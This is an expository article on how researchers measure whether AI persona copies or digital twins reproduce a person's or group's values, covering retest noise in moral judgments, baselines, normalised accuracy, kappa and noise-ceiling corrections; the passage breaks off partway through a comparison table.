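# Measuring whether an AI system has reproduced a person's or group's values

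## The question and the terms it needs

Developers can prompt or train an AI system to judge as a particular person or group would. Market researchers and social scientists build such systems to try out questions before they pay for human respondents, and some computer scientists have proposed using them for moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a donated kidney. The literature calls these systems digital twins, simulations or personas. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the digital twin of an individual has the simple task of answering new questions as that person would. Checking whether it succeeds is harder because there is no definitive record of a person's values. Researchers have to work from what the person says and does, and people contradict themselves.

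Suppose a woman answers 100 questions about right and wrong and about how society should work. A language model then answers the same questions on her behalf. Its prompt contains the transcript of a two-hour interview with her and her replies to some other survey questions, but none of her 100 answers. Its answers match hers on 73 questions. What can we conclude from that?

The case is invented, but the score is close to a real one. In the summer of 2024, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed and surveyed 1,052 US adults. For a 2026 revision of the paper, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answer the General Social Survey, a standard survey of social attitudes, as each of those people. The model picked the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 35%, and always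 giving the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A score of 73 out of 100 is therefore 27 points below perfect, about 14 above a predictor that ignores the individual, and only about 7 below what the woman would probably score if she took the survey again.

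The woman in this example is the *target*, the person or group whose values the system should reproduce. The language model with her interview in its prompt is the *copy*. An *item* is one question, dilemma or choice that researchers put to both, such as "May a doctor end the life of an incurable patient who asks for it?" A *held-out item* is one for which the copy never received the target's answer. All 100 items in this example are held out. A *baseline*, such as the 59.3% above, is the score of a predictor that uses no information about the individual.

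Two further terms come from psychological testing. *Reliability* is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. An honesty questionnaire that gives a man 8 out of 10 in March and 3 in April has low reliability. *Validity* is how far a measurement captures what it claims to measure. The honesty questionnaire lacks validity if its high scorers merely want to look honest. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recounts how psychologists developed formal checks of validity for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. A person's values clearly can't be verified directly either. A test needs high reliability to have high validity, but *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) stresses that reliability alone is not enough. Both terms apply to the copy as well as the target. A copy that changes its answer when someone shuffles the options gives less reliable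 measurements, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that unreliable measurement limits how much validity any study can demonstrate.

### What researchers count as values

Many psychologists start from Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions* gives his definition of values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Schwartz's questionnaire describes people in short portraits, and respondents rate how much each portrait resembles them. The result is a profile of *stated principles*, with a score for each of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power.

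Survey *attitudes*, such as approval of a policy or confidence in the courts, are more specific than values. Psychologists generally treat attitudes as expressions of values and as the link between values and behaviour. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about a situation with two possible actions. Their values predicted which action they found attractive and which they chose, but values had no further effect on the choice once the researchers accounted for attractiveness.

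Most work on AI and morality uses *verdicts*, judgments on particular cases, such as whether a man acted wrongly in reading his wife's messages. Studies least often use *choices with stakes*, decisions that cost the person money or cause somebody pain.

These kinds of evidence can give different results. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 Americans a Schwartz questionnaire and then about 110 dilemmas drawn from Reddit, each with four actions that expressed different values. Across the ten values, questionnaire scores and choices correlated at only 0.41 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). This figure compares the group's average profiles, so it does not measure the gap in a typical individual. A gap can arise because a person who endorses both benevolence and security on a questionnaire has to give one of them up when a dilemma sets them against each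 other.

Stakes can widen the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each, which they could spend to spare a stranger a series of electric shocks. The participants saw the shocks in a recording presented as a live video feed. Another 26 people only imagined the situation. Only 7% of those who imagined it said they would keep any money at the stranger's expense, but everyone who faced it kept some, £12.52 on average. The difference is large, but it isn't a clean measure of hypocrisy, because the two conditions used different people and the imaginary version asked a single question while the real one had twenty rounds of up to £1 each. In a second study, adding more context to the imaginary version moved the answers towards the real behaviour.

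A later experiment compared the same people's hypothetical and real choices. The social psychologist Dries Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later. There they could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. The preprint *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that 794 people took part across two studies and that their hypothetical answers predicted their real choices only moderately. When participants faced the choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain evenly. Recording only the first choice would have missed this concern for fairness.

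A copy may therefore reproduce one kind of evidence and miss another. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real money. The best-informed copies, which did so well on survey attitudes, predicted people's choices in the games with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Saying that a copy "has her values" is rather vague without adding whether this means her principles, attitudes, verdicts or choices.

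### Three ways to make a copy

The easiest method is to put a description of the target, a *persona*, into a language model's prompt and instruct the model to answer as that person, without changing the model itself. Personas range from a handful of demographic facts to an entire interview, and the difference matters a good deal. In the study by Park and colleagues, copies given only demographics scored 60.4%, hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

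Fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the model's weights by training it on human answers. One person seldom gives enough answers for this, so researchers usually train on many people's answers and still supply a persona for the individual. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on some participants' survey answers and tested it on the others. With interviews and surveys as personas, the fine-tuned model reached 75.2%, against 69.0% for the same model without the extra training. With only demographics as personas, it reached 62.2%. Apparently the training taught the model to use information about a person but could not make up for missing information.

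The remaining method is older and needs no language model. Researchers show one person a series of pairs, such as two patients who both need a kidney, and record which she picks. They then fit a statistical model to her choices. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this for dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit somebody. Their model describes each outcome $x$ by its features (how many victims, how old and so on) and gives it a score $\mu_x$, the sum of those features multiplied by the person's weights. The appeal of an outcome varies randomly around its score from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever outcome appeals more at that moment. With the amount of variation that Noothigattu and colleagues assume, the probability that she prefers $a$ to $b$ is

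$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(\mu_a - \mu_b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of half a point gives 69%, and a lead of two points gives 98%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make her recorded choices most probable. The result is a copy that anyone can inspect, since her weights are a short list of numbers, but it can only judge cases that fit the chosen features.

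### Why raw agreement means little

Some scoring methods give even a useless copy a high score. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had each already answered more than 500 questions, and built copies from those answers. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the copy earns 0.833. The copies averaged 0.748, while random answers earned 0.629. The same language model with no information about anybody earned 0.734, only 0.014 less than the copies.

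That comparison used two different baselines. Random answers show how generous the scoring is. A model with an empty persona shows how well a model can score from general knowledge about people alone, and is normally harder to beat. A third option is to draw on the known distribution of answers in the population. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used the second and third kinds in a study of personality rather than values. They gave four models, including GPT-4, a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them. They also did better for people near the middle of each trait than for people at the extremes. Since most people are near the middle, a copy that gives everyone a middling score will have a low average error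 even though it contains no information about any individual.

A score is also uninformative if the copy's input contains the target's answers, because a match then shows only that the copy can look them up. Park and colleagues removed each question from the survey data in the prompt before they asked it. They also screened 54,694 pairings of survey items and interview questions for near-duplicates, and dropped 27 items. They estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one in ten scored items, and give grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Some of those inferences have little to do with values. For example, the model can infer that a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

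Leakage can also come from a model's original training data. Peng and colleagues raise this worry about earlier tests that relied on well-known surveys and experiments, and they wrote new tests partly for this reason. The philosopher Joshua May has a similar concern about moral dilemmas. According to an article on his work in UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, language models have in effect memorised the published test questions and the commentary on them. The training data will rarely contain a private individual's answers. It more likely contains the usual answer to a famous question, which raises the scores of both the copy and the empty persona, so comparing the two should catch much of the problem.

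### One person, a group, and the reasons behind an answer

The target can also be a group, which changes what counts as success. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18 million choices from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They designed their method to fit a model to each voter, merge these into one summary model, and use that model to decide new dilemmas by a simulated vote. The summary model represents the voters collectively and need not match any one of them.

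Copies that are more accurate about individuals can be less accurate about the group. Suppose 60 out of 100 people answer yes to an item. If their copies all answer yes, 60 of the copies are right, but the group looks unanimous. If each copy instead answers yes at random with 60% probability, the copies reproduce the split closely, but on average only 52 of them match the people they represent. A researcher who wants to know how opinion divides should prefer the random copies, but they are no use to someone who wants a stand-in for her own judgment.

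Predicting a person's answers is also different from reproducing the values behind them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. If a man ignores a patient's age up to 70 and counts it heavily after that, a weighted sum fitted mostly to younger patients will give age almost no weight. It will predict his choice between nearly every pair of patients, but fail when one of them is 80. Keswani and colleagues argue that matching how people decide may matter more than matching their decisions.

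May and his co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, make a related distinction for AI systems in general, between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving acceptable answers based on morally relevant considerations). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites the term "facsimile problem" for a model that imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. How much this matters for a copy depends on its use. Prediction alone is enough for a pollster pretesting a questionnaire, but not for someone who delegates decisions to the copy. Those decisions will include cases that no test covered, where two rules that agreed on every test item may give different answers. What a copy must share with its target to count as having the same values is disputed.

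The evidence starts with how consistently people themselves answer. Researchers then test copies on held-out moral judgments and survey answers, and compare them with relatives and partners who try to predict the same person's responses. They also compare the copies' answers with the spread of opinion in a group, and reword items or change the context to see whether the answers change.

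## How consistent people are, and what that does to a score

Researchers can only test a copy against the answers its target gave on a particular day. If she would have answered differently a week later, some of the mismatches between her and the copy come from her own inconsistency. To find out how many, researchers ask people the same items twice. A person's *retest agreement* is the share of items she answers the same way both times. *Noise* is the part of her answers that changes between occasions for no lasting reason.

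### The same dilemmas a week later

Psychologists routinely report how stable questionnaire scores are over time, but they have seldom checked whether single moral judgments are stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In a sacrificial dilemma, somebody can save several people by causing the death of one. For example, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient during an operation and use his organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

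The first and second ratings correlated at 0.66 on average, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. About 49% of ratings shifted, typically by two points. Many of these shifts were only changes of degree, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from favouring the killing to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Reversals were least common in the surgeon dilemma (8%) and most common in a dilemma about diverting a gas leak from a room with five workers to a room with one (20%).

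A few careless participants could not have produced this pattern, because only 5% of people repeated their ratings exactly on all six dilemmas. Still, 46% never reversed a judgment, and 33% reversed exactly one.

Inconsistency is not troubling when it comes from someone changing her mind after thinking a dilemma over. To see how often this had happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third session, again about a week later, and analysed the 241 people who completed it and passed its attention check. Changes made for a reason should last, but people who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not predict whose judgments changed. When asked directly, 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind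 about at least one. These people accounted for about 17% of the shifts and 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions.

None of these checks is decisive. People are often wrong about why they changed an answer, and someone who is still thinking may well change it twice. Ratings also became slightly more consistent over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between the second and third sessions. Still, most of the changes look more like noise than considered revisions.

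The available comparisons give little sign that people are steadier about other moral questions than about sacrificial dilemmas, even though those dilemmas are meant to be hard. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people to rate general statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. An earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), analysed the answers of 127 people who had completed it three times. Over the first two and a half years, between 44% and 51% of ratings shifted, depending on the kind of moral concern, and between 13% and 20% reversed. Over the following year, 10% to 15% reversed. Two other studies repeated the questionnaire after about a month and found retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 in one and 0.46 to 0.75 in the other.

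People reversed their moral opinions about as often after two and a half years as after one week. If their opinions drifted steadily, the longer gap should have produced far more reversals. The comparison is rough, since the people and the items differed, but it suggests that most reversals reflect variation from one occasion to the next.

The earlier *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017) also found a correlation of 0.66, but concluded that people's moral judgments were robustly consistent. In that study, 122 adults answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's *average* over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of single dilemmas. In an average, a stray yes on one dilemma can cancel a stray no on another, so the single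 answers were probably less stable than the average. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgments from each participant across eight contexts and found nearly perfect consistency once they combined the judgments.

Both conclusions can be true. A person may lean towards saving the greater number year after year and still give unpredictable answers about the gas leak. So when testing a copy, a person's overall score is a much steadier target than her answer to any one item.

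### Who gets the kidney, asked again and again

Two sessions cannot show whether a person has changed her mind for good or goes back and forth. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain from the transplant, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. The researchers analysed answers from the 19 people in a first study and the 52 in a second who had answered at least half the questions. When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people stuck to their own usual choice more than 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs in the second study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 chose the same patient every time on every repeated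 pair.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer, on average, when they departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who has no preference between two patients can pick a different one each time without having changed her principles.

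Members of the same group then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They planned five sessions, about two days apart, and analysed data from the 404 people who validly completed at least three. Each session contained 60 comparisons between kidney patients described by eight features. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

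People changed their answers much more often on the hardest pairs, where four features favoured each patient, than on the easiest, where nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also measured how hard each comparison was for each individual. They fitted a weighted sum of the features to that person's other choices, much as Noothigattu and colleagues did for self-driving cars, and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer. They were also less stable among people who took more features into account and, to a smaller extent, among people who took longer to answer.

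Boerstler and colleagues note that close comparisons reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another, because almost any set of weights gives the same answer to an easy comparison. A test made of easy items will therefore have high retest agreement but will hardly distinguish a good copy from a mediocre one. Hard items distinguish them better, but much of what the test then records is noise.

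Keswani and colleagues then asked whether people's underlying way of deciding had changed, not just their answers to a few repeated pairs. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 choices and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched, but the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

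Models fitted to different sets of 60 choices from one person would differ somewhat even if the person never changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating participants who applied a fixed rule without error, such as choosing whoever had waited longer and moving to the next feature only in a tie. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88% of all possible comparisons, compared with about 80% for a real person's sessions and about 74% for two different people. Limited data alone therefore produced 12 points of disagreement, and people's inconsistency perhaps added another 8.

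The remaining gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with strangers is only six points. This probably understates the true gap, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to single sessions. Those single-session models contain more error from limited data, which lowers the self-agreement figure.

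People also seem to change in different ways. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models:

- 147 people were stable on both measures, and 49 had stable answers but less stable models. Both groups relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them.
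- 55 people had unstable answers but stable models. They weighed many features throughout, and their way of deciding hardly changed.
- 153 people were unstable on both measures. The importance they gave to each feature kept moving, and they answered faster than the group of 55. They may have treated each case afresh or answered partly at random.

It is impossible to tell from a person's choices alone which explanation is right for them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need people's reasons. The explanation affects which of two conflicting answers a copy should reproduce.

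Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on the pooled choices of all participants. The difference was only 5 points with GPT-2, but it made more errors than the small network for every group. In three out of four tests, the small network's errors for the most unstable group also increased as the choices it had to predict differed more from its training data.

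The held-out choices contain noise, which no model can predict, so the 16 points may not all reflect a failure to learn these people's values. To tell how much of the error is avoidable, we need to know what the best possible predictor would have scored.

### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

Many studies divide the copy's agreement with a person by that person's agreement with herself on a retest. The result is called *normalised accuracy*. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and the copy matches 72% of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.90. The copy can also match more of her answers than she repeats, which gives a score above 1, even though it seems unlikely to know her better than she knows herself.

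Suppose that each time a person sees a certain item with two options, she picks option A with probability $p$, regardless of what she picked before. This is a standard way to model choice. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed 91 choices between lotteries that 142 people had made twice, and accounted for the number of reversals by assuming that choice is inherently probabilistic. It reports that earlier experiments often found reversal rates of 20% to 30%. Other theorists regard reversals as error around a fixed preference. The calculation below works under either view.

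She repeats herself if she picks A twice or B twice, so her retest agreement is

$$R = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Now let a copy pick A with probability $q$. It matches her answer with probability

$$M(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

A copy that picks A as often as she does has $q = p$, so $M$ equals $R$ and its normalised accuracy is 1, as one would hope. But if A is the option she picks more often, $M$ keeps rising as $q$ rises, so the copy that matches her most often always picks A ($q = 1$), which gives $M = p$.

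With $p = 0.9$, she repeats her own answer 82% of the time, and the faithful copy matches her at the same rate. A copy that always gives her usual answer matches her 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10. It scores above 1 because retest agreement compares two noisy answers, while this copy's accuracy compares one noisy answer with a fixed one.

| Chance that she picks her likelier option | Retest agreement, and score of a copy that wavers as she does | Score of a copy that always picks her likelier option | Normalised accuracy of the unwavering copy |
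|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A normalised accuracy of 1 can therefore hide mistakes. Suppose a woman's $p$ is 0.9 on every item, and a copy always gives her likelier answer on 90% of the items and always gives the other answer on the rest. The copy matches her on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of occasions, which equals her retest agreement, so its normalised accuracy is 1 despite the errors.

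This matters more if copies are more consistent than people, and they may be. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a retest reliability of 0.93 over repeated runs for simulated survey respondents built with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with a pooled figure of 0.78 from published studies of humans.

The best attainable score can be higher than retest agreement, by an amount that depends on how a person's inconsistency is spread across the items. Suppose a woman repeats 82% of her answers. She might give her usual answer 90% of the time on every item, in which case the best predictor scores 90%. Or she might always give the same answer on 64% of the items and toss a coin on the other 36%, in which case the best predictor scores only 82%. In general, if average retest agreement on two-option items is $R$, the best attainable score lies between $R$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2R-1}\right)$.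 Narrowing this range takes more than two sessions, because both patterns produce the same agreement between two. In the kidney studies, people were almost perfectly steady on some pairs and unsteady on others, which suggests that people usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

The 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues report in their kidney study is the rate at which people depart from their usual choice, so it estimates $1-p$, not disagreement between two sessions. A person who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time has a retest agreement of 68%. When a comparison appears only a few times, even guessing produces a "usual" choice. Somebody who tosses a coin on each of six occasions will, on average, make their more frequent choice 66% of the time. The 14% of ratings that reversed in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong does compare two sessions directly, so the two studies'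 figures are not comparable until one is converted.

Asking someone the same questions several times allows a better estimate of the ceiling than a single retest. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used a suitable method for a different purpose. Ten people judged which of two sentences was more probable. The researchers predicted each person's choice from a majority vote of the other nine, which gave a lower bound on the ceiling, and then from a majority vote of all ten, which gave an upper bound. With enough sessions, the same method could work for one person, using her answers from different sessions in place of the ten people's answers.

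Another remedy is to measure the copy's inconsistency separately. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) asks each simulated person every question twice, then divides the correlation between the two sets of answers by the same correlation for humans. A ratio of at least 0.9 counts as human-level, but when the researchers choose between designs, they penalise any departure from 1 in either direction, so a copy gains nothing by being perfectly consistent. Whether a copy should be inconsistent at all depends on its purpose. A simulated survey needs realistic noise, but few people would want a stand-in to reproduce the judgments they make on bad days.

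### Where the scale should start

Another weakness of normalised accuracy is that it treats zero agreement as the starting point, although no sensible predictor scores zero. Ratios near 0.9 are common in this literature. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), for example, describes a set of digital twins whose accuracy of 71.7% is about 87.7% of the human retest figure. A reader might conclude that the twins had captured nearly everything they could.

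*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to report a model's score as a percentage of human consistency. The paper reconstructs the scoring for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins of people. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses on numerical items. When people answered twice, their two sets of answers scored 81.63 against each other. A language model with information about each person scored 72.65, or 89.0% of the human figure. A baseline that predicted the average human answer to each item for everybody scored 75.56, or 92.6%.

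The obvious repair is to measure from the baseline:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{retest} - \text{baseline}}.$$

A copy that only equals the baseline now gets 0, and one that matches people as well as they match themselves gets 1. The model in *Item-Mean Surrogates* gets $(72.65 - 75.56)/(81.63 - 75.56) = -0.48$. It did worse than a baseline that ignores the individual, which the 89.0% figure did not show. The best copies made by Park and colleagues score 0.67 by the same formula, with the most common answer as the baseline and the 79.5% retest figure for the General Social Survey as the top of the scale.

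Economists use almost the same formula under the name *completeness*. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) introduced it to measure how much of the predictable variation in people's behaviour a theory captures. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) writes it as a model's reduction in error divided by the largest reduction achievable. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of choice under risk, was 95% complete at predicting what sure sum people would consider as good as a given lottery, even though its raw error looked large. The best available model of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete.

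Completeness puts the *best achievable* prediction at the top of the scale, whereas the rescaled score above puts retest agreement there, which is too low. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* estimates the best achievable prediction with a lookup table, which predicts for each distinct case from what people did in that same case. Suppose everyone in a sample answers yes to an item with probability 0.9. The baseline, always predicting yes, scores 90%, while retest agreement is 82%, so the bottom of the scale is above the top. A poor copy that matches only 80% of answers then gets $(80-90)/(82-90) = 1.25$, which is above the intended maximum of 1. Even when the baseline is slightly below the retest figure, the denominator is so small that a change of a point or two in either one changes the score greatly. A weak baseline, such as random guessing, also inflates the score.

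Chance correction deals with a related problem. Two people who both answer yes to 90% of items will agree on 82% of them even if their answers have nothing to do with each other. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that such independent answering would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

In this example $\kappa$ is 0. Keswani and colleagues used a version of this formula to compare the models from different sessions, so that a participant whose models nearly always favoured the patient on the left would not appear stable for that reason alone.

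Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from how often each answer occurs overall, but not for agreement that comes from what people have in common. On a test with 50 acts that everybody approves of and 50 that everybody condemns, answers split evenly between yes and no, so chance agreement is 50%. A copy that gives the popular answer every time gets a kappa of 1 for any target, even though it contains no information specific to that target.

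Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't remove the noise in a person's own answers. Suppose a woman leans towards yes on half the items and no on the other half, and gives her likelier answer with probability $p = 0.9$ each time. Chance agreement is 50%, so her retest agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.64. A copy that always gives her likelier answer agrees with her 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80. No copy can do better here, and this maximum is the square root of her retest kappa.

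### Correcting a correlation for noise

The square root is an instance of a rule that psychologists have used for over a century, named after Charles Spearman. If two measurements are noisy, the correlation between them is smaller than the correlation between the things they measure:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of target} \times \text{reliability of copy}}.$$

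Even if a copy is perfect and completely steady, with a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, its measured correlation with the target can reach only the square root of the target's reliability. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which concerns models of brain activity, defines it for a single recording as the correlation between that recording and the signal without its noise. The limit is a square root because noise lowers a retest correlation twice, once for each noisy measurement, but lowers the correlation with a noiseless prediction only once.

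Ratings of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas had a retest correlation of 0.66, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.66}$, or about 0.81. A copy whose predictions correlated at 0.60 with people's ratings would have an estimated true correlation of $0.60/0.81 = 0.74$. Dividing by 0.66 instead, as for normalised accuracy, would give 0.91 and make the copy look much better than it is.

If the copy's own reliability is below 1, the formula can correct for that too. With a reliability of 0.93, the estimate rises from 0.74 to 0.77. The corrected figure estimates how well the copy would do if somebody averaged its answers over many runs. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to a user who asks the copy only once, because the noise in its answer is part of the performance she gets. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports corrected correlations between people's personality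 scores and their twins' scores, along with uncorrected comparisons of individual answers. Publishing both lets readers see how much of a result comes from the correction.

Spearman's formula makes several assumptions about noise that moral surveys can break. One is that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next. If people remember their first answers and repeat them to stay consistent, reliability comes out too high, the correction is too small, and the copy looks worse than it is. This is why the names in the dilemmas were changed and the patients in the kidney studies were shuffled.

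Real changes of opinion, by contrast, lower the retest correlation, and the formula treats them as noise and raises the copy's score to compensate. A longer interval between tests leaves more time for such changes, so it makes the scoring more lenient. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* acknowledges that human retest figures include these changes. For one of its surveys, most participants had answered again after ten days, but for the General Social Survey the researchers had to rely on a panel with a two-year interval.

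A copy's corrected score can be too high when the information used to build it and the test answers come from the same day. Suppose a man has a furious argument with his landlord just before his interview and survey. The argument affects both what he says in the interview and how he answers survey questions about property and fairness. A copy built from the interview may then match answers that he would not repeat two weeks later. Any correction based on his retest agreement assumes that the temporary variation in his answers is unrelated to the copy's predictions. Here the two are related, so the correction makes the copy's score too high. Researchers can check for this by also scoring the copy against his later answers.

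Finally, a single correction treats all items as equally noisy, which they aren't. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compared people's retest accuracy (0.82 on average) with a language model's accuracy (0.76) on 68 questions from Twin-2K-500. The model tended to do worse on questions that people answered less consistently (a rank correlation of 0.64). The researchers suggest that ambiguous wording makes these questions hard for both. That may be right, but some correlation would appear even if the wording were clear, because any predictor is less accurate when people's answers are unpredictable. Errors on items that people answer the same way every time are much stronger evidence of flaws in the copy, and one average correction hides them.

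Collecting more answers is safer than correcting for noise afterwards. If one answer has reliability $r$, and the noise is independent each time, the average of $k$ answers has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

If a single answer has a reliability of 0.66, averaging two answers raises it to 0.80 and averaging three raises it to 0.85. The ceiling on a copy's correlation rises from 0.81 to 0.89 and then 0.92. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows the same principle with many raters instead of repeated answers from one person. People rated how safe streets looked in pictures, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, for a ceiling of about 0.37. Averaging the ratings of each picture raised the ceiling to 0.74. The model's predictions correlated with those averages at 0.26, roughly 35% of the ceiling, so noise in the human ratings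 could explain only part of its poor score.

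## What could count as the same values

Noise corrections help researchers estimate how closely a copy matches a person's answers, but they don't show whether matching her answers amounts to sharing her values. Sharing her values could mean giving the same answers, giving each answer with the same probability, or weighing the same considerations for the same reasons. It could also mean responding as she would to new facts and settings, or giving the answers she would endorse after careful reflection, even if they differ from her current ones. A copy can meet some of these criteria but not others.

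To compare them, we can imagine a volunteer named Ruth who chooses between pairs of kidney patients like those in the larger study by Keswani and colleagues. In the study's sample comparison, patient A has waited nine years for a kidney and would gain 25 years of life from it, while patient B has waited three years and would gain 15. A also has more dependents, drinks less, could work more after the transplant and is less likely to reject the kidney. Ruth picks A. Almost any copy would do the same, so we learn very little from her choice about what she cares about.

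### Same answers from different weights

Most tests use the simplest criterion, which is whether the copy gives the same answers as the person. Suppose Ruth considers only three of the study's eight features. She gives a patient 5 points for each dependent, 1 point for each year of life gained and 1 point for each year on the waiting list, then picks whoever has more points. Her copy also adds up points but gives 3 for each dependent, 2 for each year of life gained and 1 for each year on the waiting list.

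The table applies both sets of weights to the six comparisons that Keswani and colleagues repeated in every session, and to a seventh invented one. Each difference is A's value minus B's, so a positive lead favours A.

| Comparison | Difference in dependents | Difference in life years | Difference in waiting years | Lead by Ruth's weights | Lead by the copy's weights | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
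| 1 | −2 | +5 | −6 | −11 | −2 | Both B |
| 2 | +1 | +10 | +2 | +17 | +25 | Both A |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −9 | Both B |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | +4 | −6 | −2 | Both B |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | +2 | −13 | −14 | Both B |
| 6 | −3 | +5 | −6 | −16 | −5 | Both B |
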